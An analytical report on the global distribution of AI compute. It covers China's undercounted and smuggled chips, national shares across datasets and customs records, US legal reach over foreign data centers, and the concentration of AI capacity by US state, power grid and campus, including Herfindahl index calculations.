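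Xie and colleagues based their projection on expansion plans that companies and governments had disclosed. Public evidence about individual sites in China is scarce, so this method is bound to miss a great deal. Their figure is best read as the amount of Chinese AI capacity they could document. The 15.2 TWh of electricity use they project for China in 2030, an average draw of only 1.7 GW, is probably too low for the same reason.

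### Hidden buildings and idle chips

Everlyn and colleagues make the strongest case that outsiders undercount China. They track more than 1,000 data centers there, totaling over 24 GW, and dispute the common view that the country is full of empty data centers. The largest hyperscaler in their data leases nearly 5 GW, a fifth of the national capacity. These figures come from SemiAnalysis' paid model and cover data centers of every kind. Still, if AI used 2.5 GW four years from now, that would be only about a tenth of the existing fleet, which is a surprisingly small share.

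The missing chips are probably spread over many smaller data centers, not concentrated in a hidden rival to Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye searched the main Chinese data center hubs and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger: VNET Bayin and a Huawei campus in Wuhu. If it all ran 910C chips, a gigawatt of IT power at Z.AI's site would provide around 500,000 H100e, six times as much as Horinger. Either the search missed by far the largest AI site in China or, more likely, most of Z.AI's site is still empty.

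Official totals may be too high, mostly because they can include chips that are hard to use. In October 2024, The Star reported a glut of AI data centers with weak demand and mismatched GPUs. Government-built centers often had to use domestic hardware and software, and a former manager at the AI company SenseTime said domestic GPUs worked only with certain models. China Mobile's center in Harbin had 18,000 domestic GPUs, which would add their full peak speed to a national total whether or not anyone could use them.

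This evidence is two years old, and demand for AI has grown greatly since. The software problem has persisted. Epoch AI considers Huawei's software far less mature than Nvidia's, so an Ascend chip probably delivers a smaller share of its peak speed than an Nvidia chip does. H100e figures for Chinese chips therefore probably overstate their usable compute too.

Low occupancy can refer to empty racks or idle chips. A map of compute should leave out empty racks, which contain no compute, but include idle chips, because their owners could start using them at any time. The 76% figure for Horinger refers to racks, whereas the complaints about weak demand are mostly about chips. If officials derive their totals from the planned capacity of data centers, empty racks would inflate those totals, but the published figures don't show whether officials calculate them this way.

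The official total for the end of 2025 is also not clearly too high as a count of chips. If it measures 16-bit performance, it equals about 1.6 million H100s. ChinaTalk estimates that legal imports and Chinese-made chips come to about 1.4 million H100 equivalents, or 1.8 million with smuggled chips. If the official total measures 8-bit performance, it would be far below both estimates. Site lists clearly miss most of the compute, whichever total is right.

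### Chinese users, foreign addresses

More than a third of the compute in ChinaTalk's estimate is outside China. Chinese companies rent it from cloud providers or have others build clusters for them, often with Nvidia chips that they couldn't legally import. The largest uncertainty is a cluster that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, uses through Oracle in Johor, Malaysia. The estimate also includes projects by Tencent and Alibaba elsewhere in Southeast Asia, and some capacity in Europe and the United States.

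ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers how much of their compute serves companies with headquarters in China, and none would say. Without those figures, the estimate ranges from 600,000 to 1.8 million H100e. DayOne's Nusajaya site in Johor alone has 584,000 H100e, and the owner of its chips is unknown, so learning who uses the site could change the estimate considerably.

The delay in sending data to chips abroad probably doesn't prevent Chinese developers from using them for large training runs, since a run can take place thousands of miles from its developers. ChinaTalk cites the delay as a reason to doubt that such runs are possible, but a reader argued in the comments that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle. If Chinese developers can use chips abroad for large runs, a count of chips on Chinese soil would understate what Chinese companies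 can train, by an amount that only their cloud providers know.

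## Which countries host the world's AI compute, and who owns it?

By the best current estimates, the United States hosts about 70 to 75% of the world's AI compute and China about 10%. Every other country appears to have far less. American companies probably own a larger share than the United States hosts, because they also run data centers abroad.

### National shares by dataset

Pilz and colleagues' web search for GPU clusters and Xie and colleagues' inventory of AI-oriented data centers both give national shares. In October 2026 Epoch AI added an estimate that doesn't depend on finding sites. Its AI Chip Imports explorer combines customs records with domestic chip production figures. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何,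 2026), a Taiwanese news report, explains that customs data are useful because Taiwanese factories package nearly all advanced AI chips, which then have to cross a border to reach data centers elsewhere.

| Dataset | Date | Unit | Coverage | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU clusters | March 2025 | 16-bit performance | 10–20% | 75% | 15% |
| AI site inventory | 2024 | Power capacity | Unknown | 67% | – |
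| AI site inventory, projected | 2030 | Power capacity | Unknown | 73% | 5% |
| Chip imports | Since 2022 | AI compute | Nearly all, in principle | 72% | 10% |

The AI Data Centers database covers an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute, but Epoch AI doesn't give percentages by country. Five US states (Texas, Ohio, Virginia, Nebraska and Iowa) have 37 of its 99 sites. China is badly underrepresented. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers as China places three* (Liang, 2026) reports that only three sites were Chinese in July 2026, when the database had more than 60 sites and covered about 27% of the world's AI compute. Those three, Horinger, VNET Bayin and Zhangbei, together have less than 2% of the compute in the database, far below the 10% in the customs-based estimate.

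### What low coverage allows

Suppose a dataset covers a fraction c of the world's AI compute and finds a share s of it in one country. Let u be that country's share of the compute the dataset misses. Then:

True share = c × s + (1 − c) × u

Nobody knows u, but it has to be between 0 and 1. The true share is therefore between cs and cs + 1 − c:

| Dataset and country | c | s | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
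|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU clusters, US | 0.15 | 0.75 | 11% | 96% |
| GPU clusters, China | 0.15 | 0.15 | 2% | 87% |
| AI Data Centers, US | 0.46 | 0.80 (illustrative) | 37% | 91% |

By itself, the GPU clusters dataset can't rule out that China has most of the world's AI compute. The range of possible values for a country's global share always has width 1 − c, where c is the fraction of the world's AI compute that the dataset covers. A higher or lower share within the dataset moves this range without narrowing it. Only better coverage or outside information can narrow it.

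For the United States to have more than half of the total, a smaller share of the missing compute has to be American. The minimum is 46% with the GPU clusters figures and 24% with the illustrative figures for the AI Data Centers database.

These bounds also assume that the listed compute is correct and that c is known. Epoch AI's 90% interval for c, the database's coverage, is 30% to 79%. If 80% of the listed compute is American, the true American share could be anywhere from 24% to 94% at 30% coverage, and from 63% to 84% at 79% coverage.

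### Facts that narrow the range

Chip supply limits China's possible share of the world's AI compute more than any other factor. US export controls bar Chinese buyers from getting Nvidia's best chips, and Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. 何 reports that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of the compute, so its average chip is about half as powerful as those elsewhere.

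Smuggling is the main uncertainty in China's share. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China through 2025. The median, 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's total, which implies a total of about 2 million H100e, or 9 to 10% of the world's AI compute at the time. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips reached China. At the ratios of compute to power in the older and newer buildings at Nusajaya, that would be 1 to 2 million H100e. Even if the higher figure is right and all of it arrived by the end of 2025, China's share would be about 16%, far below 87%.

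A third country is unlikely to have a large hidden share of the world's AI compute, because its electricity use would be hard to hide. A fifth of the world total is now about 8 million H100e. At the 1,100 H100e per megawatt typical of the largest sites, that would need more than 7 GW of IT power, or about 9.5 GW with cooling and other overhead, which is close to New York City's peak demand of 11 GW. A country could hardly have connected that much new load without grid operators, equipment suppliers and journalists noticing. This argument is much weaker for China, which has plenty of electricity and is limited more by its supply of chips.

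Chip purchases by company provide a check on the United States' 72% share of the world's AI compute. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The other 29% includes nearly all of China's 10%, so at most about 19 percentage points of it can be in the United States. The five companies must therefore have at least about 53 of their 71 points there, or three quarters of their compute. This is quite plausible, since they own the chips at four of the five largest known sites, all of them American. SemiAnalysis, which has its own commercial data, also found in January 2025 that most existing and planned AI data center capacity was in the United States and its closest allies, mainly the United States.

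The customs estimate also has errors, because chips can move on after their first recorded destination. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares the two countries' records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 107,000 H100s at $30,000 each. That is only about half a percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but almost a fifth of the estimated total at Nusajaya. Diversion on this scale could badly distort the figure for Malaysia while barely affecting the one for the United States.

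The true American share could be outside roughly 60 to 80% only if the customs records and both searches for sites were all considerably off in the same direction. Both searches have the weakness of depending on what companies disclose, but the customs records don't.

### Was the web search "broadly representative"?

Pilz and colleagues argued that the distribution in their dataset was "broadly representative" even though they had found only 10–20% of the world's capacity. For national shares to be representative, the dataset must cover about the same fraction of each country's capacity, but that fraction can be low. For example, a search that found 15% of the chips in the United States and 15% of those in China would still give the correct ratio between the two countries.

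The claim holds up fairly well for the United States. The customs-based 72% includes deliveries from the first half of 2026, when 何 reports that the American share of new compute was 78%. If capacity grew 2.6-fold a year, those six months account for about 38% of the total, and the American share of everything delivered before 2026 was about 68%. 何 also cites an earlier Epoch AI estimate of about 75% for the end of 2025. The 75% that Pilz and colleagues found is at the top of this 68–75% range.

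Without xAI's Colossus, the American share would have been about 69% and the Chinese share about 18%.

The dataset probably overstated China's share of AI compute, even though the search missed nearly all of ByteDance's and Tencent's chips. A Federal Reserve note (2026) treats the dataset's Chinese figures as lower bounds. That is right for the amount of compute, but China's share can still be too high if the search missed even more elsewhere. Google holds around 25% of all AI compute sold since 2022, and about three quarters of that is in its own TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. TPUs therefore make up almost a fifth of the world's AI compute, and the search found fewer than 4% of them.

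The national shares came out roughly right partly because large omissions in both countries offset each other, which is a poor reason to trust the rest of the distribution. The dataset's size threshold also excludes most of the compute a small country is likely to have. For countries with shares of a few percent or less, the ranking could depend on whether one owner issued a press release.

The data are also old, since the search ended in March 2025. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* calculates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has been doubling about every nine months. Roughly four fifths of the AI compute that exists now was delivered after the search ended.

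### The Gulf, Europe and the rest of Asia

Outside the United States and China, most of the large numbers are plans. These are from the GPU clusters dataset, in which Epoch AI recorded them in 2025:

| Country | Planned capacity | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 5 GW campus, including 1 GW for Stargate | 2029–2030 |
| South Korea | 3 GW site | 2028 |
| Saudi Arabia | DataVolt, 1.5 GW; Humain, up to 500 MW | 2030–2031 |
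| France | Fluidstack, 1 GW; Sesterce, 850 MW at three sites | 2028 |
| India | Reliance, 1 GW | 2027 |

Some entries are very rough. The dataset lists 500,000 chips for Fluidstack's site in France, with a note that these could be single GPUs or modules of two. The figure for the first phase of Humain's project in Saudi Arabia is much more definite, at 18,000 Nvidia GB300s, or about 45,000 H100e.

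Xie and colleagues project far less capacity outside the United States. In their 2030 ranking, the United States has 35.3 GW, China is second with 2.5 GW, and the United Kingdom is third with 1.4 GW. The next seven countries together have about 12% of the 48.5 GW total, an average of 0.8 GW each. Either the Korean or the Emirati project would put its country above the United Kingdom if finished on schedule, so Xie and colleagues must have left both out of their inventory or discounted them heavily. That may be sensible, but it means the ranking below second place depends on which announcements an analyst believes.

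In the same projection, British electricity use for AI grows 28-fold from 2024, to 8.1 TWh. That implies an average draw of only 33 MW for the whole country in 2024, a third of the IT power of one building in Abilene. Some of the growth may come from facilities that already existed in 2024 but had published too little to be counted.

The evidence of large-scale compute already running is strongest for Malaysia. Nusajaya has about 1.4% of the world total, more than twice as much as the three listed Chinese sites combined. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* described Malaysia as on track to become the world's third-largest data center country by 2026, counting data centers of every kind. Xie and colleagues expect electricity use for AI to rise 8.1-fold in Malaysia and 9.7-fold in India between 2024 and 2030. For Japan, they report a 3.8-fold increase in emissions from AI data centers, which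 is an even less direct measure of compute than electricity use.

Counting planned compute as if it were already running produces implausible rankings. Voronoi (2025), a data graphics site, ranked the United Arab Emirates second with more than 23 million H100e and Saudi Arabia third with over 7 million. The Emirati figure is more than the whole world had at the end of 2025. It supposedly came from about 188,000 chips, which would be more than 120 H100e per chip. A B300 counts as about 2.5.

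Planned sites in the GPU clusters dataset account for nearly all of that total. The dataset lists the 5 GW campus at 20 million H100e, with no chip count, and lists Stargate separately at 2.5 million, although Stargate is part of the campus. Voronoi's American total of 39.6 million probably has a similar problem. The dataset lists 20 million H100e for a rumored Meta campus that Epoch AI rated "unlikely".

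Which plans succeed may depend mostly on how soon they can get electricity. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) modeled the finances of data centers in different countries and found that getting power quickly matters more than energy prices or tax incentives. A one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100 MW American data center more than $500 million over its life. The United States and the United Arab Emirates ranked highest. The Emirati ranking is a reason to take the country's plans more seriously than its current compute would suggest, though not to count them as the full 23 million H100e.

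US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent expects the American share of global computing power to reach 80% by 2028, according to IANS's *US to have 80 per cent of global computing power by 2028* (2026). If 78% of new compute keeps going to the United States, its share of the total will approach 78% but never pass it. For the share to reach 80%, more than 80% of new compute would have to go there.

### The answer changes with the unit

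The American share varies from 20% to 72% depending on what analysts count:

| What is counted | Date | US share |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud regions with AI chips | End of 2024 | 20% |
| Data centers of every kind | 2026 | 45% |
| Capacity of hyperscale data centers | 2025 | 54% |
| Power capacity of AI-oriented sites | 2024 | 67% |
| AI compute delivered | Since 2022 | 72% |

The 45% figure comes from Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds*, which cites the insurer Allianz Trade's count of 5,427 American data centers. The 54% figure is the Synergy Research Group estimate that Richardson and colleagues use. The American share is higher in measures closer to AI compute because American AI sites tend to be larger and have newer chips than those elsewhere.

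The United States comes first in all these estimates of AI compute or AI power, with a share well over half. The size of its lead over China is much less certain. The ratio is 5 to 1 in the GPU clusters dataset, about 7 to 1 in the customs data, and 14 to 1 in the power projection for 2030, which almost certainly understates China. China ranks second in installed compute in the GPU clusters and customs data, but behind Malaysia in the AI Data Centers database and behind the Gulf states in a ranking that includes plans.

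### Location and legal control

Hosting a data center doesn't give a government full control over it. Liu and Turobov (2026) argue in *AI supply chain country report* that neither the location of an activity nor the headquarters of the company behind it establishes government control by itself. The report records the two separately. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of these activities happens on Swiss territory. Vietnam has the reverse pattern, with one position held by its companies and four located on its territory.

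A state can claim legal authority over what happens on its territory, and over its citizens and companies when they act abroad. Richardson and colleagues call the second kind of claim a "jurisdictional hook" when it reaches a foreign data center through the company that operates it. The United States and China both have laws that require their companies to hand over data wherever they store it. An operator could also record how customers use the chips, or cut off a customer who breaks a rule. Whether a government can make an operator do these things depends on the company's cooperation, on agreements with the host country, and on which government is better placed to enforce its demands.

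To estimate how far such claims could reach, Richardson and colleagues used their list of 775 foreign projects, some of which are only planned. The projects are in 123 countries and have $360 billion of reported investment. The researchers searched country by country with the AI search tool Perplexity until the third quarter of 2024 and checked the results by hand. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the data center or provided its cloud services.

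| Operator | Projects | Investment | AI projects | AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Unidentified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

US companies operate between 48% of the investment, if none of the unidentified operators are American, and 84%, if all of them are. Among projects with a known operator, the American share is 75%, both overall and for AI.

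The paper reports that foreign companies operated about 53% of the investment, which combines the American share with the Chinese share of 5%. But the Chinese share includes projects inside China, where those companies are domestic. Their projects outside China account for only 1% of all the investment, so the foreign total should be about 49%.

The wording of the search may have affected the result. The standard question to Perplexity was whether a country had any "sovereign compute projects", including partnerships with large companies, which favors projects with political backing over ordinary commercial data centers. The list of default operators also includes Equinix, which mainly rents out space and power. Such companies usually know much less than cloud providers about what their tenants' chips are doing, so the US government has less leverage through an American company of this kind.

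Richardson and colleagues then combine American territory with American operators abroad:

0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 = 0.76

By this estimate, the United States could claim some authority over 76% of the world's compute, or 80% with the 56% figure for AI investment. The formula mixes the capacity of existing hyperscale sites with money for projects that may never open. It also applies the foreign average to China, where American companies operate very little. Using the customs shares instead, and excluding China's 10% from the foreign share, gives 0.72 + 0.18 × 0.56, or about 82%. These figures are rough, but under any of these assumptions American legal reach over compute extends well beyond American territory.

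For other governments, this means that a local data center may still be subject to a foreign power's control. Weighted by investment, US companies were the only identified operators in 26 countries, and Chinese companies were the only ones in eight. Only Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia had both. A country could avoid both US and Chinese companies by using a domestic operator, but it would still be exposed to US export controls, because every AI project with published details on its GPUs used American designs.

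### What ownership data show about place

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides the world's AI chips by company instead of by country, starting from estimated sales. Nvidia has said that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data center revenue. To allocate Nvidia chips, Epoch AI splits that half among the hyperscalers using analysts' estimates, then adjusts the result if it doesn't fit a company's capital spending. The hyperscalers' share of all AI compute is higher than half because Google and Amazon also have large numbers of chips they designed themselves.

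None of these steps requires knowing where a chip is, so the ownership data wouldn't change if Microsoft moved 100,000 GPUs from Georgia to Norway. The data helps locate chips only when combined with other evidence, as in the calculation that the hyperscalers must have at least three quarters of their chips in the United States. Epoch AI also assigns a significant minority of the compute to "Other" owners, who aren't hyperscalers, large cloud companies, leading AI developers or Chinese customers. Even the nationality of these owners is unknown.

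Ownership is also a poor guide to who uses AI chips, because most leading AI developers rent theirs. Epoch AI converted OpenAI's disclosed data center power into roughly 1.7 million H100e, most of which would appear in the ownership data under companies such as Microsoft and Oracle. In September 2026 Epoch AI therefore started a separate dataset on users, described in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The dataset covers only five leading developers, so the customers behind much of the world's rented compute remain unknown.

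Renting also changes national shares. ChinaTalk's estimate for chips inside China comes to 8 to 9% of the world total at the end of 2025. Adding the chips that Chinese companies used abroad raises the share to 13 to 14%.

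## How concentrated is AI compute within one region, power grid or campus?

Three states have about half of the AI capacity that analysts can find in the United States. The inventory by Xie and colleagues lists 9.2 GW of AI-oriented capacity in the country in 2024, with 52% of it in Texas (1.9 GW), Virginia (1.8 GW) and Tennessee (1.1 GW). The Tennessee figure is doubtful because it may include buildings that opened later, but halving it would only lower the three states' share to 49%.

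The inventory projects that Texas will have 12.1 GW in 2030, a third of the American total and a quarter of the world's 48.5 GW. The next largest states are Louisiana (3.8 GW), Pennsylvania (3.6 GW) and Virginia (3.0 GW). Most of this capacity is planned or recently built. More than 10 GW of the Texas capacity did not exist in 2024, and Louisiana's AI data centers used almost no electricity that year.

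Texas also comes first in a much larger dataset. *The Environmental Costs and Geography of U.S. Data Center Expansion* (Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber, 2026) uses the data company Aterio's list of 5,105 US campuses, which covers data centers of every kind, including those announced by March 2026. If companies built all of them on schedule, US capacity would reach 430 GW by the end of 2030, nearly nine times the inventory's figure for AI worldwide. After Texas, the largest states would be Virginia, Georgia, Ohio and Pennsylvania.

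Louisiana, second in the inventory, isn't in the top ten of this list. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues treat their total as an upper bound because many announced projects will fail, but they consider the locations of the announcements a useful guide to where the successful projects will be. That seems reasonable for Texas, which leads by either method. The ranking of the states below it depends on how an analyst discounts planned projects, and one very large campus can move a state several places.

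### The largest campuses

The five largest running campuses in Epoch AI's AI Data Centers database have 4.4 GW of IT power, or 28% of the 15.7 GW at all running campuses in the database. Their order is less certain than their combined share. On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI still ranked New Carlisle first and put Colossus 2 at 946 MW, 300 MW below the current estimate. Using the older figure for Colossus 2 would change the five campuses' share to 27%.

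The inventory's four largest campuses in 2030 have 10.1 of its 48.5 GW (21%), although they make up 1% of its 391 AI-oriented facilities. They are Project Matador and Stargate Abilene in Texas, Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana, and Wildcat Ridge in Pennsylvania, whose operator is undisclosed. Only Abilene is among the five largest sites running today. The drop from 28% to 21% isn't evidence that AI compute will spread out, because the two lists include different sites and discount planned capacity differently.

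The 2030 figure depends partly on projects that may not happen, such as Matador. Its developer, Fermi America, found its first anchor customer only in August 2026 and still had to worry about how long its cash would last (Bleeker 2026, *Fermi Lands Its First Anchor Customer And Names A CEO*). An agreement from the same month for a power complex of about 2.6 GW is only a framework agreement (Pattanaik 2026, *Hillcore to build 2.6GW power complex at Fermi Matador site in US*). If Matador's capacity is 2.5 GW, about average for the four campuses, removing it would lower Texas's share of the world's 2030 capacity from 25% to 21%.

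Other rankings of future campuses look quite different. Cleanview ranks sites by their capacity at full build-out, whereas Epoch AI includes only what it expects companies to finish in the next two or three years:

| Campus | Epoch AI, planned IT power (MW) | Cleanview, full build-out (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Fairwater Wisconsin | 2,263 | 2,401 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,925 | 2,202 |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | 1,632 | 6,500 |
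| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,531 | 2,844 |

Hyperion is the only campus in Epoch AI's top five, Cleanview's top ten and the inventory's top four, and Cleanview's figure for it is four times Epoch AI's. A forecast of the largest campuses' share therefore depends mainly on how far a few projects progress.

### Assigning a site to a power grid

Grid boundaries follow the territories of utilities, which often cross state lines. *Power & grid demand*, a web page that compiles federal statistics, reports that seven large grid operators, including ERCOT in Texas and PJM in the Mid-Atlantic and parts of the Midwest, together cover about 71% of US electricity demand. Elsewhere, utilities such as the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) run their own grids.

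To assign a data center to a grid, an analyst has to find its exact location, identify the utility that supplies it, and look up who operates that utility's transmission lines. Knowing the state isn't enough, because a state can be split between grids, as Indiana is between PJM and its western neighbor, MISO. Amazon's New Carlisle campus is on the PJM side, because the local utility, Indiana Michigan Power, belongs to a company whose lines PJM operates. DC Hub's *Amazon Web Services AWS New Carlisle Indiana*, an entry in an online directory, wrongly lists the campus under MISO. A second New Carlisle record in the same directory, *Amazon AWS Data Center*, gives coordinates in Indiana but lists the site on India's national grid, in the Chennai market. Adding up the directory's capacity by grid would assign more than a gigawatt to the wrong operator, and might count some of it in the wrong country.

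Texas is the most important case because so much planned capacity is there. ERCOT runs the grid for most of the state, but not for the area around Amarillo in the north, where Fermi America plans to build Matador. In December 2025, Fermi America (2025) announced an agreement for up to 200 MW with Southwestern Public Service, a utility in the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), so Matador's grid supply is outside ERCOT. The first 86 MW was due in January 2026 through the utility's own 115-kilovolt network, according to Converge Digest's *Fermi America Secures Up to 200MW for 11GW Project Matador* (2025).

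ERCOT's connection queue cannot be used to track Matador's progress, and the pause in ERCOT's approvals since August 2026 does not cover a connection to an SPP utility. Emissions estimates can also be wrong. Xie and colleagues use one grid average for each American state, so they would apply the Texas average to any electricity that Matador takes from SPP.

The 200 MW is also less than 2% of the 11 GW that Fermi America wants to build at Matador. The campus's own plants would have to supply nearly all of the power, so assigning the whole site to SPP would be almost as misleading as assigning it to ERCOT.

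### Colossus 2 and other sites with their own power

The main gas plant for Colossus 2 is in Southaven, Mississippi, about 1.5 km from the data center in Memphis, Tennessee. According to Gauld and colleagues, its turbines had a combined rated capacity of 1,771 MW by August 2026. Epoch AI suggests that xAI may have put the turbines across the state line to get faster approval.

The campus's chips may not all be in Tennessee. Hardiman's *SpaceXAI asks for more power* describes a campus that spans the state line, and Cleanview lists a former warehouse in Southaven, Mississippi, among the company's properties. If that building holds chips, a map that lists the whole campus under Memphis counts some of Mississippi's compute as Tennessee's.

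SpaceXAI has also asked TVA to supply the campus directly. If TVA agrees, Colossus 2 will become a large load on a grid it now mostly bypasses, even if its chips stay the same. A useful database would therefore record a site's location, the location of its power plants and its grid connection separately, with a date for each.

Many more sites plan to generate their own power. Xie and colleagues project that behind-the-meter capacity at AI sites in Texas will rise from almost nothing in 2024 to 5.3 GW in 2030, or 52% of the state's additions. That would leave at most about 6.8 of the 12.1 GW to draw on public grids. Across the United States, they expect behind-the-meter plants to provide 20% of AI-oriented sites' electricity.

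The estimate includes such a plant only if there is evidence that it will supply a data center's routine demand. Backup generators and contracts with power plants elsewhere on the grid don't qualify. The estimate depends on announced plans and assumes that sites keep their initial power supply through 2030, whereas Epoch AI expects nearly every data center to connect to the grid eventually.

### Two measures of concentration

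The simplest measure of concentration is the share of capacity at the largest few sites, such as the 28% at the top five. It doesn't show how evenly capacity is divided among those sites or among the rest.

The Herfindahl index uses every share. Economists mainly use it to measure how concentrated a market is among companies, but it works equally well for places:

Herfindahl index = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

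Here s₁ is the share of the first place, s₂ of the second, and so on. Squaring gives large shares more weight. The index is 1 if one place has everything and 0.1 if ten places have a tenth each. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized places that would give the same index.

The five largest sites are enough to show how the result depends on the boundaries:

| Site | State | Grid | IT power (MW) | Share of the five |
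|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Tennessee | Mostly its own plant | 1,246 | 28.2% |
| New Carlisle | Indiana | PJM | 1,037 | 23.5% |
| Stargate Abilene | Texas | ERCOT | 824 | 18.6% |
| Prometheus | Ohio | PJM | 676 | 15.3% |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Georgia | Southern Company | 636 | 14.4% |

By state, the two largest shares add up to 52%, and the index is:

0.282² + 0.235² + 0.186² + 0.153² + 0.144² = 0.21

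By grid, New Carlisle and Prometheus merge into a single PJM share of 38.8%. The two largest shares then add up to 67%, and the index is:

0.388² + 0.282² + 0.186² + 0.144² = 0.29

The first result is equivalent to an even split among 4.7 states, and the second to an even split among 3.5 grids. They differ only because the same data centers are grouped differently. Counting Colossus 2 as part of TVA's grid would not change the index, since none of the other four sites is on that grid.

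When capacity is measured in H100e instead of megawatts, PJM's share falls to 33% and the grid index to 0.27, because New Carlisle's Trainium2 chips provide less compute per megawatt than the Nvidia chips at the other sites.

Grouping by grid instead of by state raised the index here because PJM combines two states on the list and no listed state is split between grids. It could lower the index in a table for 2030, where Matador and Abilene would count together under Texas but separately by grid.

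### The effect of missing small sites

Because the database misses many small sites, it makes the largest campuses look more dominant than they are, but the two measures don't suffer equally. Suppose again that the missing compute is on 370 sites of 50 MW, and that the 94 listed sites outside the top five have equal capacity, about 120 MW each:

| Measure by campus | 99 listed sites | With 370 small sites added |
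|---|---|---|
| Share of the five largest | 28% | 13% |
| Herfindahl index | 0.022 | 0.0055 |
| Equivalent number of equal sites | 45 | 180 |

The top-five share falls by about half, but the index falls by three quarters because it squares each site's share. When the total roughly doubles, each listed site's share halves, so its square falls to about a quarter. The small sites add very little back. An index calculated from a partial list is therefore even more inflated than the top-five share.

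The missing sites affect measured concentration by state and grid only if they are distributed differently from the listed ones. They are probably more spread out, since small sites fit into existing buildings in many cities, so the published lists probably overstate regional concentration too.

PJM may be an exception. None of the five largest sites is in Virginia, which is on PJM's grid and has more data centers than any other state. Adding small sites there could raise PJM's share even as the largest campuses' shares fall.

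### Counties, cities and regional grids

*Urban infrastructure and fossil fuel industrial legacy drive US data center siting*, a study in *Nature Cities*, analyzes 4,283 facilities from the directory Data Center Map. About 93% of them are in an urban area or within 5 km of one. In 148 cities with at least three data centers, the study used an algorithm to sort the facilities into two to six clusters per city. Facilities were typically about 1.8 km from the center of their cluster, and the clusters were about 23 km apart. Because the minimum was two clusters, the algorithm would split up even a city with all its data centers in one business park.

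The study also found that a single provider ran more than half the data centers in 52% of the cities that had any. That share is high partly because many of those cities have only one or two data centers. More importantly for AI, the study gives every facility equal weight, so Stargate Abilene counts the same as a small colocation center in Dallas.

Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues find that new construction is moving away from populated areas. The planned sites are in census tracts (small areas used for population statistics) with about a fifth of the population density of tracts without data centers. The average size rises from 21 MW for sites that opened in 2010–2023 to around 100 MW for sites opening in 2024–2030. These results fit the pattern of large AI campuses in rural areas, but the data don't separate AI from other computing.

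The paper is a weaker source on concentration by campus, because Aterio had power figures for only about half the sites. For most of the others, the researchers used the average for the same state and year. This makes sites of different sizes look alike, so a Herfindahl index by campus would probably be too low.

*Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (Ma, 2026) examines whether companies build power plants where data centers are located. It compares the floor area of data centers in each county with the generating capacity that companies added there between 2010 and 2024. It uses double machine learning, which predicts both quantities from factors such as income and population density, then tests whether the parts those factors don't predict are related.

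A 2.7-fold increase in floor area was associated with about 3 MW more new generating capacity, or 2 MW after Ma limited the influence of extreme values. The relationship was positive in the West and negative in the Northeast. Even if the effect is real, it is tiny compared with the needs of an AI campus, since 3 MW would power only about 25 of Nvidia's GB200 racks. A county is also a poor unit for this question because electricity crosses county lines easily. The plant that supplies Colossus 2, for example, is in a different state. The data end in 2024, before most of the largest AI campuses opened.

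Chen and colleagues' Power Stress Index is the projected electricity demand of a region's data centers in 2030 divided by the region's generating capacity. They treat values above 0.25 as high stress. Oregon is above that level. Virginia, Nebraska and Washington are between 0.20 and 0.30, and Texas is below 0.10.

These values have the same problems as the underlying forecast, which leaves out developers such as SpaceXAI and Fermi America. The estimate for Texas is probably too low. Xie and colleagues expect the state's AI data centers to use 50.8 TWh in 2030, while Chen and colleagues say only that Texas is one of five regions above 15 TWh. But sites with their own power plants strain the grid less than their total demand suggests.

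### Ireland and Johor

Ireland has the highest index value that Chen and colleagues report, at nearly 0.5. It has only a small part of the world's AI capacity, and much of its data center demand comes from ordinary cloud computing. But its grid is small and much of the demand is around Dublin, so the grid operator in effect stopped accepting new data centers there in 2021. Texas could have a quarter of the world's AI capacity in 2030 and still have a lower index value. A region's share of the world's compute matters for estimating what the world would lose if the region failed, but a local grid planner cares more about how much of the region's own power supply data centers use.

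Most of Malaysia's known AI compute is in Johor, a state across a narrow strait from Singapore. DayOne's Nusajaya and Kempas sites are both in Johor, and Nusajaya alone has 3% of the IT power in Epoch AI's database. Xie and colleagues project that AI electricity demand will grow eightfold in Malaysia by 2030 but only 58% in Singapore. These national figures divide what can be seen as one data center market, since Johor and Singapore are so close. Their power supplies are more separate because each has its own grid operator.

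### What one outage could stop

A region's share of capacity can overstate how much compute one failure could take offline. PJM has 39% of the IT power at the five largest sites, but its grid extends from New Jersey to northern Illinois, and a single fault is very unlikely to black out all of it. New Carlisle and Prometheus are hundreds of kilometers apart. Two campuses with different owners could also lose power together if they depend on the same substation, but the campus index would treat them as independent.

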